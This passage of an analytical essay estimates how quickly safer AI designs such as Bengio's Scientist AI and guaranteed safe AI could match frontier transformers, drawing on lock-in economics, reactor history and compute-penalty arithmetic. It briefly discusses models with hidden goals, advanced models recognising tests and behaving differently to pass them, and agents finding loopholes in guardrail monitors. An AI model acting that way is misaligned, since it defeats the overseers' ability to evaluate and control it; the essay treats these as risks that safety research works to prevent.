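Suppose the predictors that random starting weights would produce are grouped by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the limit would be one in a billion.

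Assuming C exists, the proof takes only a few lines. The important question is whether C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice.

To illustrate the case for a small R, they use the example of a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might require the predictor to approve 100 bad replies to each of them. If one predictor in 100 would make any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 would be (1/100)^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

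Bengio and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the illustration is weakest on this point. Errors in a neural network often have a common cause. A predictor that had wrongly learned that flattering a distressed person is harmless might misjudge most of the 10,000 replies at once. The relevant probability would then be close to the probability of that one misconception, which could be one in 100 or worse. Bengio and colleagues recognise that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, but argue that it should be rare among predictors that fit the data equally well and that training gives it no special advantage. Both claims are plausible, but neither follows from the theorem.

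Many answers that each add an acceptable risk could together add an unacceptable one. The safety case therefore also assumes that the total risk from a perfect predictor used behind the guardrail would stay within the limit.

Researchers could test part of the argument by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those that fit about equally well. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, while finding none would be weaker evidence for it, since the search might have missed some.

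LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) notes that, besides misuse and honest mistakes, the argument does not cover larger agents built on the predictor, groups of interacting predictors, or training records that someone has chosen to steer the results. Leaving out agents matters most for catching up, because agents do much of the work companies buy frontier models for.

### Why Bengio expects a short catch-up

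In the April interview, Bengio said that his approach would not take a decade because it is so close to the current design. The predictor can use a transformer or whatever network works best. Improvements to memory or continual learning in ordinary models would carry over. The raw text would be the same, with labels added. He also considers the new objective closer to pretraining, which works very well, than to reinforcement learning, which is harder.

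Bengio even expects Scientist AI to be more capable than an ordinary model of the same size. Its reasoning has to break down into statements whose probabilities fit together, whereas an ordinary model can write a persuasive argument that does not support its answer. He also thinks a system that learns causes will cope better with new situations, because the laws behind events stay the same when the events change. Wiblin objected that companies would already be investing if this were true, but Bengio replied that the companies did not yet understand the proposal, partly because he had not published the mathematics.

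Bengio is right that changing only the objective avoids a lot of work, because his team doesn't need a new kind of chip, network or source of text. In machine translation, the lack of these explains many of the years between a good idea and a competitive system.

But changing only the objective can still require much more compute, because the objective determines how much a network learns from each piece of text. Diffusion language models also change only the objective, and plain masked diffusion has a compute penalty of about 14 to 18 times.

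Scientist AI requires at least one obvious kind of extra computation. For each record, the explainer has to propose statements and the predictor has to evaluate them. If training required ten such evaluations for every one in ordinary pretraining, and the network learned no more from each record, the compute penalty would be about 10. If the network learned much more from each record because of the explanations, the penalty could be below 1. Bengio does not expect the cost to be "really significantly different", but finding out would require an experiment.

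The ban on rewarding consequences may be a bigger obstacle. An ordinary coding agent tries to fix a program, runs the tests and learns from the result, thousands of times. Scientist AI could learn from records of such attempts, including those by other agents, and Bengio argues that this would teach it which actions achieve which goals. But it could not keep adjusting itself based on whether its own latest attempts succeeded. Its developers would have to add those attempts to the records and retrain it, or use examples from agents trained in the ordinary way. The second option is cheaper but would tend to keep Scientist AI behind the systems it learns from.

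Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor close to the ideal would retain everything needed to predict the next token, using the same architecture, data and compute as an ordinary model. They have not tested whether current training methods can produce such a predictor. Even if they can, a predictor that matched an ordinary pretrained model at predicting text would have caught up with only the first stage of frontier training.

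### The plan and the money

LawZero wants to start with small demonstrations and then persuade others to pay for a large one.

| Step | Purpose | Does the proof apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Train models with under 10 billion parameters from scratch | Compare honesty and ability with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data | Only if training meets every condition |
| Fine-tune existing models | Show the same effects in more capable systems | No |
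| Use the predictor as a guardrail for other companies' agents | Block harmful actions soon, without replacing the agents | Only if its training meets every condition, and only to the predictor |
| Train a full-scale agent | Compete with the frontier | Not yet, since the July proof excludes agents |

For the second step, Bengio would probably take a model that has finished pretraining but not reinforcement learning, and continue training it with the new objective and labelled data. He hopes deception will fall steadily during this training, with no loss of ability. LawZero has already found that any loss of ability will be hard to measure. Most of the open-weight models it tried did worse on benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had trained them too closely on those benchmarks.

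The guardrail comes first because companies could add it to the systems they already have. If an agent proposed to install a software patch, for example, the predictor would estimate the probability that the patch causes harm, and the guardrail would block it if that probability were too high. *AI Safety* treats the guardrail as one part of a system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

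It is uncertain how large a guardrail has to be. Bengio thinks it needs less compute than the agent it watches, because it specialises in predicting harm. But he also criticises today's small monitors because a smarter agent could find loopholes in them, and he agreed with Wiblin that this could also happen to a Scientist AI much less intelligent than the agent. If the guardrail has to be as capable as the agent, developers would need to train two frontier models, roughly doubling their compute. The guardrail itself would then have to reach the frontier, at least in understanding what the agent is doing.

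Bengio concedes that the full agent would need about as much compute as the best current models, and he said that "my little nonprofit wouldn't be able to do that". He estimates that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions of dollars, and he hopes that companies, governments or philanthropists will pay.

LawZero's budget has grown quickly. The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* reports that LawZero had raised over US$35 million, up from US$30 million at its launch in June 2025. In February 2026, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero's research as a possible area of cooperation between the two countries. On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million (roughly US$200 million). That is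 probably more than enough for the small demonstrations but far less than a full-scale agent would cost.

Small models are cheap by comparison. The main training run of Steerling-8B took about 161,000 chip-hours, which would cost under $500,000 at an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour. Even if Scientist AI had a compute penalty of 10, LawZero could have paid for such a run before the new funding. The work holding up a demonstration is therefore probably designing the objective and labelling the data.

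In April, Bengio expected the engineering to take "the coming year or two", with more computing power and staff to speed it up. When Wiblin suggested training a rough version within a year, Bengio said that was the plan. The theory paper followed in July, but none of the papers on LawZero's research page in late November presented a trained Scientist AI. The experiments described there tested ordinary models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, which could often detect when researchers had disturbed their internal numbers. Catch-up time starts with the first working demonstration, so it has probably not started for Scientist AI.

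### How much of the proof would survive

The rough version would not have the guarantee. Bengio said "probably the math doesn't apply" because it would not meet all the conditions, but he thinks it would probably be fine anyway. Fine-tuning an existing model would also lose the guarantee, because the proof assumes random starting weights.

If LawZero fine-tuned an existing model, it would have to rely on tests of honesty, as other developers do. Bengio warns that the most advanced models recognise tests and behave differently to pass them. A fine-tuned Scientist AI might inherit this ability, so good scores would be weaker evidence than the same scores from a model trained from scratch. The cheapest way to build a capable system would therefore lose most of the design's safety advantage. It could still produce a useful monitor, because a predictor trained differently may be less likely to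 share the faults of the agent it checks.

Even a model that met every training condition might contain information that its answers do not reveal. AI safety researchers call the problem of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge." In ordinary networks, nobody knows where to look for this information. Scientist AI reduces the problem by stating its hypotheses in natural language, so people can ask directly whether a claim is true. Its explanations must also help it predict the data, which discourages empty rationales.

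Bengio and colleagues accept that this is only a partial solution, because the network could hold beliefs that never appear in words. They argue that safety doesn't require uncovering all of these, since a hidden goal would be dangerous only if it produced a coordinated pattern of wrong answers, which the theorem is meant to show is unlikely. The argument therefore depends again on the size of C and R.

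A forum post about an earlier result of Bengio's, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, raises the related question of whether anyone can enforce the condition behind such a guarantee without assuming what the guarantee is supposed to establish. The July paper is open to a version of this criticism because its main condition, that training does not greatly increase the share of dangerous predictors, is already a large part of what a worried reader would want it to prove. Still, the paper reduces a vague worry about hidden goals to two quantities that researchers can argue about and partly test.

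Another critic, in *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, expects the system to run into the same alignment failures as AI agents. The danger is greatest when someone turns the predictor into an agent. This is easy to do with a program that queries the predictor for how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal, then chooses the best. But a program that searches hard for high-scoring actions will also find some whose risks the predictor has underestimated. To address this, Bengio proposes training one network both to choose actions and to judge harm, and keeping it from optimising where its judgments are uncertain. He says the same kind of mathematics covers this agent, but the July paper does not include that proof.

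The simplest objection is that the work may come too late. Wiblin suggested that fixing the worst faults of present systems might cut the risk of disaster from 50 to 10 per cent, while a much better design could remove at most the remaining 10 percentage points. Bengio answered that researchers should try both, and that he finds even a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying unacceptable. He also wants each stage of the plan to be useful if time runs out, which is another reason to build the guardrail first. Bengio's arguments are good reasons to fund the project, but they don't make it more likely to finish in time.

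### A proof about a model of the world

Guaranteed safe AI has stricter requirements. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, described it in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI's actions will meet the specification if the world model is right, or at least puts a limit on the probability that they won't.

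Suppose an AI controls the water in a tank. Each minute it can add 6 litres or none, and between 2 and 4 litres drain away. If L is the present level, u the water added and d the water drained, the world model is

next level = L + u − d, where d is between 2 and 4

The specification requires the level to always stay between 20 and 90 litres. The AI proposes adding 6 litres whenever the level is below 50, and otherwise adding nothing.

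The verifier can prove that this is safe if the tank starts with between 46 and 54 litres. Below 50, the level rises by 2 to 4 litres, so it cannot pass 54. At 50 or above, it falls by 2 to 4 litres, so it cannot drop below 46. So the level is still between 46 and 54 a minute later, and the same reasoning applies to every minute after that. The proof covers every possible pattern of drainage, including patterns that testing would have missed.

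The AI that proposed the rule could be an ordinary transformer whose internal workings nobody can interpret, because the proof depends only on the rule. But if a pipe cracks and the tank starts to lose 10 litres a minute, the real tank will run dry, even though the proof is still valid for the tank in the model.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024, with Dalrymple as its director. The programme set out to develop languages for writing world models and specifications, use AI to help write and verify them, and try the method on practical problems such as running electricity grids. A grid is a sensible place to start because engineers already have good equations for it and can define failure fairly precisely.

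Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that formal verification will not extend to the threats people worry about most. A proof is about a symbolic model, so it applies to the world only as far as the model does. Modelling how a new molecule would affect the human body, for example, would require far more detailed biology than anyone has, as well as precise measurements of the body's starting state. Dickson doubted that AI would help enough with these problems before it became dangerous.

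Supporters can answer part of this. A world model can give ranges or probabilities instead of exact predictions, as the tank model does for drainage. A guarantee can also be useful even if it covers only one machine or network. With help from AI, the cost of formal proofs fell sharply in 2026, faster than Dickson expected. But the main objection remains, because a proof cannot establish that the world model it relies on is accurate.

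### Writing down harm

Bengio, who helped to describe this approach, now has a different objection to it. He told 80,000 Hours that an absolute guarantee requires a formula that gives 1 if an event is harmful and 0 otherwise, which he considers "essentially impossible" wherever people and society are involved. For example, nobody has a formula for undue pressure on an elderly parent, although a safe water level is easy to define.

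Scientist AI describes harm in ordinary language instead. If a description has several reasonable meanings, the predictor should account for all of them. Suppose an action would certainly count as harm under one meaning and not under another, and the predictor assigns the first meaning a probability of 20 per cent. It would then give a 20 per cent probability of harm, and a cautious guardrail would reject the action.

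This makes the problem easier, but someone still has to choose which harms to name. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition of harm that could withstand a system searching for loopholes would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They argue that their definition can be imperfect because only the guardrail and the safety analysis use it, and training never rewards the predictor for avoiding the named harm. An agent built on the predictor would be more likely to exploit flaws in the definition, because it would search for actions that pass the guardrail.

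To be competitive, guaranteed safe AI would need a world model that covers what a general assistant does and a specification of what the assistant should not do. Both are missing, and compute would not be the main obstacle, because a developer with ten times as many chips would still lack them. The system that proposes actions could be a frontier model, and AI agents could search for the proofs.

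AI could draft the specification and the world model, perhaps very quickly, but somebody would then have to check that the specification describes what people want and that the model matches the world. Checking a model of how patients respond to a new drug would mean waiting for patients to respond. A guaranteed safe controller for a power grid could arrive fairly soon without bringing a guaranteed safe general assistant any closer, because its specification would not define any of the harms an assistant might do to the people it talks to.

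## Lock-in, path dependence and sunk investment

A safer design could work well, cost no more to train than a transformer and still find few users, because many technologies become more valuable as more people use them. Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether this can lock a market into an inferior technology. Most AI spending goes into buildings, power and chips that another neural network could also use. Years of accumulated software and experience are a stronger obstacle. So is the lack of incentive, since a company that switched only for safety would pay for the change while everyone else shared the benefit.

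### Two technologies and a random queue

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) describes a market where users arrive one at a time in random order and each permanently adopts technology A or B. Half the users (type R) would prefer A if nobody else used either technology, and the other half (type S) would prefer B. A user's payoff also rises with the number of people who have already chosen the same technology (n_A or n_B).

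| User | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | a_R + r × n_A | b_R + r × n_B |
| Type S | a_S + s × n_A | b_S + s × n_B |

Here r and s are the value that each earlier user adds. An S user gives up B, the natural favourite, when

a_S + s × n_A > b_S + s × n_B

n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S)/s

The lead A needs is therefore the strength of the S users' preference divided by the value of one extra user. Likewise, R users give up A once B's lead exceeds (a_R − b_R)/r.

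Suppose each user values their preferred technology at 15 and the other at 10, plus 2 for each earlier user of that technology. A technology locks in once it leads by three users, because the lead must exceed 5/2. If R users prefer A, S users prefer B, and the first five arrivals are R, R, S, R and R, then A has four users and B has one. The next S user would get 10 + 8 = 18 from A and 15 + 2 = 17 from B, and so chooses A. Every later user also chooses A, because each new user widens the lead.

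The order of arrival decides the winner. If three R users come before three S users, all six choose A. If the S users come first, all six choose B. If the two types alternate, each technology gets three users and neither is locked in. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide to the mathematics, treats the lead as a random walk that ends when it reaches either limit. With these numbers, the walk ends after nine users on average, and if the first is an R user, A's chance of winning rises from a half to two-thirds.

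The winner can also be the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, the first user gets a payoff of 10 from A and 4 from B, but B improves faster with use and is better for everyone once it has more than 30 users. If each user considers only the payoff on arrival, nobody starts using B.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an early version of the theory, explains why small subsidies cannot rescue a technology that has fallen behind. In its first example, technologies A and B compete for R users, who naturally prefer A, and S users, who naturally prefer B. When A is three users ahead, an S user loses only 1 by choosing B, but when A is 20 ahead, the loss is 35. At that point, a subsidy for B of less than 35 changes nothing, while one above 45 would also win over the R users and drive out A instead.

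These limits change if the two technologies share improvements. Neural networks often do, since better data, training methods and chips for transformers usually help other networks too. Suppose each user of one technology also adds an amount q to the value of the other. A's lead must then exceed (b_S − a_S)/(s − q), which is 10 when q is 1.5, compared with 2.5 without sharing. A safer design that can use most of the transformer's improvements is therefore much harder to shut out than one that needs its own chips and methods.

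AI also differs from Arthur's market because it has a small number of large adopters, who choose an architecture again each time they train a new model. A single frontier developer could erase much of the dominant architecture's lead by switching to another.

### The keyboard and the Navy's typists

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, offered the standard typewriter keyboard as a real case of lock-in. Christopher Sholes rearranged the letters on his machine to stop its moving parts from jamming, and Remington took over its manufacture in 1873. By the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 of these machines. Some rival machines could not jam in this way and had a more sensible keyboard, with ten letters in the home row that could spell over 70 per cent of English words.

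Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers used Remington's QWERTY layout. Typists then learned the layout most offices had, so offices bought machines with that layout. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as an option.

David gives three reasons why typing became locked in to QWERTY. Keyboards and typing skills were useful only if they matched, each new user made the system cheaper for the others, and typists could not easily retrain on another layout. Manufacturers could change keyboards cheaply, so they built machines with the layout typists already knew, even though the original mechanical reason for QWERTY was disappearing.

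David's claim that the market chose the wrong keyboard depends on QWERTY being worse than the layout August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. David cited US Navy experiments in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) replied that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior.

*Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) explains what was wrong with the Navy's study of the Dvorak keyboard. Fourteen typists spent 83 hours learning Dvorak's layout and went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 per cent. Eighteen others took extra training on QWERTY and gained only 28 per cent. But the Navy measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Averaging the early tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's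 measured gain by almost half. Dvorak owned the patent on his layout and was the Navy's leading expert on such studies, and by one account he ran the experiment himself.

West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, had eight experienced typists type common pairs of letters on the standard and Dvorak layouts and found Dvorak 4 per cent faster. If that held for whole texts and retraining took 83 hours, a typist would need more than 2,000 hours at the keyboard, about a year of full-time typing, to make up the time spent retraining, so few people would switch. The case is therefore weak evidence that markets keep a much worse technology, but it suggests that a slightly better one can fail to displace an incumbent.

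### Three kinds of path dependence

*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, by Liebowitz and Margolis, distinguishes three kinds of path dependence. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice persists but does no harm. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known this at the time. In third-degree path dependence, people pass up an option they know is better, even though they could feasibly switch and the gain would exceed the cost of switching.

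Only the third kind is a mistake somebody could fix, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that it is common, because anyone who spots a better technology has a reason to promote it. In Arthur's second example, an owner of B could pay the first 30 users to adopt it and recover the money from later users.

They also point out that early leads can disappear. Sony's Betamax video recorder went on sale in April 1975 and had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years. VHS arrived there in the summer of 1977 and was outselling Betamax within months. It could record for four hours, against two for Betamax. Renting films and exchanging tapes made it useful to own the same format as other people, but buyers also wanted enough recording time for a whole football game.

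The industry's choice of the transformer is at most second-degree path dependence so far. It would become third-degree if somebody showed that a safer design was worth more to society than the cost of switching to it, but nobody has yet built one capable enough to test this. Even then, the remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis describe, in which a technology's owner covers the losses of early users and recovers the money from later ones, might not work, because a nonprofit that publishes its method cannot charge later users. They criticise Arthur's assumption that nobody owns the competing technologies, but it fits an openly published safer design rather well.

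### Reactors

Nuclear power is a closer parallel than keyboards because safety was part of the dispute. Most reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry away heat and sustain the nuclear reaction. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) argues that they came to dominate despite a reputation for being inferior to other designs, largely because they were adopted early and heavily developed.

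The US Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines, and the experience it paid for was used to build the first large American nuclear power station, which opened in 1957. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water plants at fixed prices that lost them a lot of money but brought in orders and experience. Liebowitz and Margolis expect the owner of a better technology to provide this kind of subsidy, but here it went to the design that was already ahead.

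One rival to the light-water reactor was the high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, which is cooled by helium and has a core made largely of graphite. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down. If cooling fails, the fuel in a light-water reactor can melt within hours, while a suitably designed graphite core warms up slowly and can lose its heat without pumps. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor, even after severe accidents.

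The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) gives a simpler explanation. In the government's experiments and demonstration plants, light-water reactors were the most economical and reliable, and the alternatives failed. Both accounts can be true, because light-water reactors had already had years of naval development before those trials, much as a well-tuned transformer has an unfair advantage over a new architecture. But some of the rivals' problems were real. Fort St Vrain, a gas-cooled plant in Colorado, closed in 1989 after a decade of frequent breakdowns.

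Timing made the early lead more important. American utilities bought all their commercial nuclear plants between 1963 and 1975, according to the Department of Energy, so a design that needed another 15 years of work missed that market. Germany started up an experimental gas-cooled reactor in the 1960s. In 2023, Chinese engineers cut off the active cooling of a demonstration plant of the same general type while it was running, and its two reactors cooled down by themselves. The safety argument was sound for that plant, but it had not been enough to win customers.

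### The hardware lottery

In a 2020 essay, *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available chips and software, whatever its other merits. Convolutional networks caught on only after two decades, when researchers found that graphics processors, developed for video games, could train them quickly.

Hooker also discusses capsule networks, an image-recognition design from 2017. Two Google engineers, Paul Barham and Michael Isard, found that one of its basic operations was easy to program on an ordinary processor but fitted badly into the standard software for AI chips. That software had fast versions of only a few popular operations, and building anything else from them involved a lot of slow data copying. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have been better with the right tools. Hooker's point is that a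 design poorly suited to the available tools leaves little evidence of how good it was, but this also makes the theory hard to test.

Engineers have since fitted their tools much more closely to the transformer. FlashAttention, a program from 2022, gives the same results as ordinary attention but avoids writing a large table of scores to the chip's slower memory. It made training a small GPT-2 model up to three times as fast. A rival architecture without an equivalent program could take three times as long and cost three times as much to train, even if its compute penalty were 1, because that penalty measures arithmetic operations, not hours.

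Some hardware is specialised too. Nvidia's H100 chip has a component called the Transformer Engine, but it mainly speeds up matrix multiplication, so it can help many other networks. In 2024 the start-up Etched announced a chip that could run only transformers. If data centres filled up with such chips, switching to another architecture would become far more expensive.

Like the typewriter makers, challengers have mostly fitted their products to what customers already had. Mamba-2, from 2024, simplified one of the original Mamba's matrices so that chips could do most of the work as large matrix multiplications, which made the layer two to eight times as fast. Adjusting a safer design in this way could weaken its safety advantage. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, for example, run slowly because their few connections are scattered. Grouping the connections into solid blocks would suit the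 chips but might make the circuits harder to read.

The alternative is to make new chips. Hooker cites an estimate that a new generation takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and the most advanced chips now cost considerably more. A design that needs new chips therefore starts years behind one that can run on existing chips.

### What $3 trillion buys

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

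Bloomberg's figure is not broken down by what another design could use, but McKinsey's *The cost of compute* (2025) offers a rough guide. It estimated that 15 per cent of the investment in AI data centres up to 2030 would go on land and construction, 25 per cent on power, cooling and electrical equipment, and 60 per cent on chips and other computing hardware. In the same proportions, $3 trillion would be about $1.2 trillion for buildings and power and $1.8 trillion for computing hardware. The true share for buildings is probably higher, because Bloomberg's total includes long leases.

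Almost any AI design could use the buildings and power of existing data centres, but only designs whose computation is mostly dense matrix multiplication could use the chips efficiently. Diffusion models, Steerling-8B and hybrids such as Kimi K3 meet this condition, and Scientist AI could too, since it can use a transformer. A weight-sparse model running on an H100's general-purpose units would reach about 6 per cent of the chip's top speed, so $1 billion of chips would do about as much work as $60 million of chips running at full speed.

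The investment is therefore a barrier only to the more unusual designs. For the others it is closer to an advantage, because the computers they would need already exist. Chips become outdated within several years, but some of the leases will last three times as long as the transformer has existed, so the companies are already counting on finding uses for the buildings long after today's models are gone.

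### Money already spent

A rational company ignores sunk costs, but it may still have good reason to keep an older technology. Suppose it has spent $1 billion training a transformer that costs $3 to run for every million tokens. A new design would cost $500 million to train and $2 to run for every million tokens. Switching saves $1 per million tokens, so it pays only if the company expects to produce more than 500 trillion tokens. The original $1 billion doesn't affect the decision, because the company has spent it either way.

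Liebowitz and Margolis state the general rule that a firm will keep its old equipment as long as running it costs less than buying and running new equipment. They class this as first-degree path dependence because nobody loses by it. In AI, the effect is short-lived, because a developer about to train its next large model has to pay for training whichever design it picks.

Other assets still favour the incumbent at that moment, because the developer can use them again only if it keeps the same design.

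| Asset | Value to a new kind of neural network |
|---|---|
| Buildings and power | Nearly all |
| Chips | Most, if the design relies on dense matrix multiplication |
| Text and benchmarks | Most, though Scientist AI needs the text labelled |
| Trained weights | Some, through conversion, but often at the expense of the safety argument |
| Tuned software | Varies with how much the architecture changes |
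| Staff experience and training recipes | Varies, and hard to judge before a large run |

MiniMax went back to full attention in 2025 partly because the software for linear attention lacked standard features. AI agents are now making this kind of software easier to write, as they have for proofs. Experience with large training runs is harder to replace. If a run costs $1 billion and an unfamiliar design has a 30 per cent chance of failing and needing a second attempt, the expected extra cost is $300 million. Small experiments can reduce that risk but not remove it, because some faults appear only in large runs.

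### Who would switch

Bengio thinks that leading companies could easily afford to test his design. He told 80,000 Hours that they lack attention rather than money, and that competition keeps them focused on small improvements to the present recipe. Training a model the size of Steerling-8B does cost very little by these companies' standards. But a company that moves its best engineers to an uncertain project takes them away from the model it has to sell next, so the lack of attention reflects a trade-off more than an oversight. Wiblin, his interviewer, doubted that companies would have the capacity to respond even to good experimental results. Bengio shared the worry and said that the best he could do was to provide strong enough evidence.

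Wiblin also suggested that a company far behind its rivals has more reason to gamble on a different design, which Bengio found plausible. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader has a 50 per cent chance of staying in front. Moving a fifth of its staff to a new design cuts this to 40 per cent, but if the old design fails, the new one has a 10 per cent chance of putting the company in front. The leader's total chance falls to 46 per cent (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.10), so it should not make the move. If a company has only a 5 per cent chance of getting in front, the same move cuts the old design's chance to 4 per cent but raises the total to nearly 14 per cent (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.10), so that company should make it.

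The gamble makes sense only if the new design is more capable. A design that can only equal the frontier cannot put anyone in front, so a trailing company that adopts it lowers its chance from 5 to 4 per cent without any gain. Moonshot, which was behind the American leaders, did adopt a new architecture for Kimi K3, but it benefited directly because linear attention saved memory on every long text.

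Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that existing compute would speed up a new paradigm. His argument has the same limit, because it explains how a company could switch quickly but not why it would. He does expect companies to look for alternatives if progress with language models stalls, and to spend a few months trying out proposals they already have. A safer design might benefit from that search if its developers had already measured how its penalty changed with scale. But companies would want a design that restored progress, so merely matching the stalled models would not be enough.

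None of these three arguments helps a safer design much if it is no more capable than the incumbent. In Arthur's terms, such a design lacks S users. If a developer gains nothing for itself from the added safety, b_S is no higher than a_S, and any lead the transformer has is enough to keep the developer using it. Most of the people the design would protect have no part in the choice.

Some customers have a private reason to prefer safety. Wiblin named banks and armed forces, which an agent's reckless action could badly harm, and Bengio expects early versions of Scientist AI to go to such users. Arthur's earlier paper describes how such a niche can last. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market until the 1920s because one was more efficient and the other could handle a wider range of cotton. Sales to a niche would keep a safer design in use and pay for improvements, but most AI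 would stay as it was.

A company has to change much less to adopt a safer part that fits into its existing systems. Google did not have to give up C++ to start using Rust, and a developer could put LawZero's guardrail around an agent without replacing the agent.

Governments can also change what developers gain from safety. Bengio mentions liability, which would make a company pay for harm that now falls on others, and a coalition of countries that would jointly fund a safer design. Arthur considered giving the pioneers of a technology a right to payment from later users, but saw that rivals could easily get around a narrow right and that a broad one would discourage further research. He also suggested that a public authority could pay for the exploration. Canadian and German funding for LawZero does this on a small scale. Such funding can produce a demonstration, but a developer that adopted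 the design alone would still bear the cost of switching while its competitors did not. A safety requirement for all developers would remove that disadvantage, provided that regulators could test whether a design met it.

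## Estimating the years to parity

A safer design that changes only the training objective could plausibly match the frontier one to five years after its first working demonstration, if somebody paid to train it at full scale. A design that also needs new kinds of data, chips or methods would more likely take eight years or longer. Both ranges come from a handful of past cases and a simple formula, and they depend heavily on how much faster the new design can improve than the frontier does.

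### The cases side by side

| Design | First demonstration | First win | Broad parity | Majority use | Compute penalty | Depth of change | Reason for adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical translation | 1988 | 1992 | About 2005 | 2007 at Google | Unknown | Paradigm | Less hand labour, better output |
| Neural translation | 1997 (toy tasks), 2014 (full scale) | 2014 | 2016 | From 2016 at Google | Unknown | Paradigm, with existing data and tests | Fewer errors |
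| Convolutional networks | 1989 | 1990s (digits), 2012 (photographs) | 2012 | 2013 to 2014 | Unknown | Paradigm | Accuracy |
| Transformers | 2017 | 2017 | 2018 | About 2019 | About 1/77 | Architecture | Better results for less compute |
| Linear-attention hybrids | 2021 | 2023 | July 2026 | Not reached | Unknown (below 1 for the related xLSTM) | Part of the architecture | Cheaper long texts |
| Diffusion language models | 2021 | 2025 (scarce text) | Not reached | Not reached | 3 to 32 | Objective | Speed |
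| Rust | 2015 (version 1.0) | Unclear | 2021 (accepted for Android) | 2025 (Google's new Android code) | Not applicable | Language, for new code only | Safety, then productivity |
| Verified kernel (seL4) | 2009 | None | 2009 (speed only) | Not reached | About 9 times the labour | Development method | Safety and security |
| Weight-sparse transformers | 2025 | None | Not reached | Not reached | 100 to 1,000 | Architecture | Research only |
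| Steerling-8B | 2026 | None | Not reached | Not reached | Not published | Added layer | Readable predictions |
| Scientist AI | Not yet | – | – | – | Unknown | Objective and data | – |
| Guaranteed safe AI, as a general assistant | Not yet | – | – | – | Unknown | Paradigm | – |

Five of the machine-learning designs reached parity, after about 17, 2, 23, 1 and 5 years (counting neural translation from 2014). The median is 5 years, but with only five cases it is very uncertain. If the five were a random sample of successful designs, the true median would lie outside the range from 1 to 23 years only if all five fell on the same side of it, which has a 6 per cent chance (2 × (1/2)⁵).

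The historical times to parity are not a random sample either, because people remember the designs that won. Suppose researchers propose ten designs in one year, and two reach parity within three years while the other eight never do. Somebody who remembers only the two winners will conclude that catching up takes three years or less, when a new design will most likely never catch up. The historical times are therefore best read as estimates of how long a design takes to reach parity if it eventually succeeds.

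None of the machine-learning designs that reached parity did so because it was safer. Rust comes closest to a success for safety.

### A formula for catching up

The compute penalty allows a more direct estimate. Let k be a new design's penalty and s its developers' training compute as a share of the frontier's. The design's effective compute, meaning its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, is s/k times the frontier's. With half the frontier's training compute and a penalty of 10, the design has a twentieth of the frontier's effective compute.

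To reach today's frontier, the newcomer has to multiply its effective compute by k/s. If it grows by a factor of h every year, this takes t years, where

h^t = k/s

t = ln(k/s) / ln h

Meanwhile the frontier grows by a factor of g every year. The newcomer draws level when

(s/k) × h^t = g^t

t = ln(k/s) / ln(h/g)

If h is smaller than g, the newcomer falls further behind every year. If h equals g, it stays ln(k/s)/ln g years behind.

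The table assumes that the frontier grows sixfold a year. Researchers measured a penalty of about 14 for masked diffusion, and the upper estimate for weight-sparse transformers is 1,000.

| Penalty k | Share s | Constant lag if h = 6, years | Years to today's frontier if h = 12 | Years to the moving frontier if h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 14 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
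| 1,000 | 1 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 7.6 |
| 14 | 0.01 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 16.6 |
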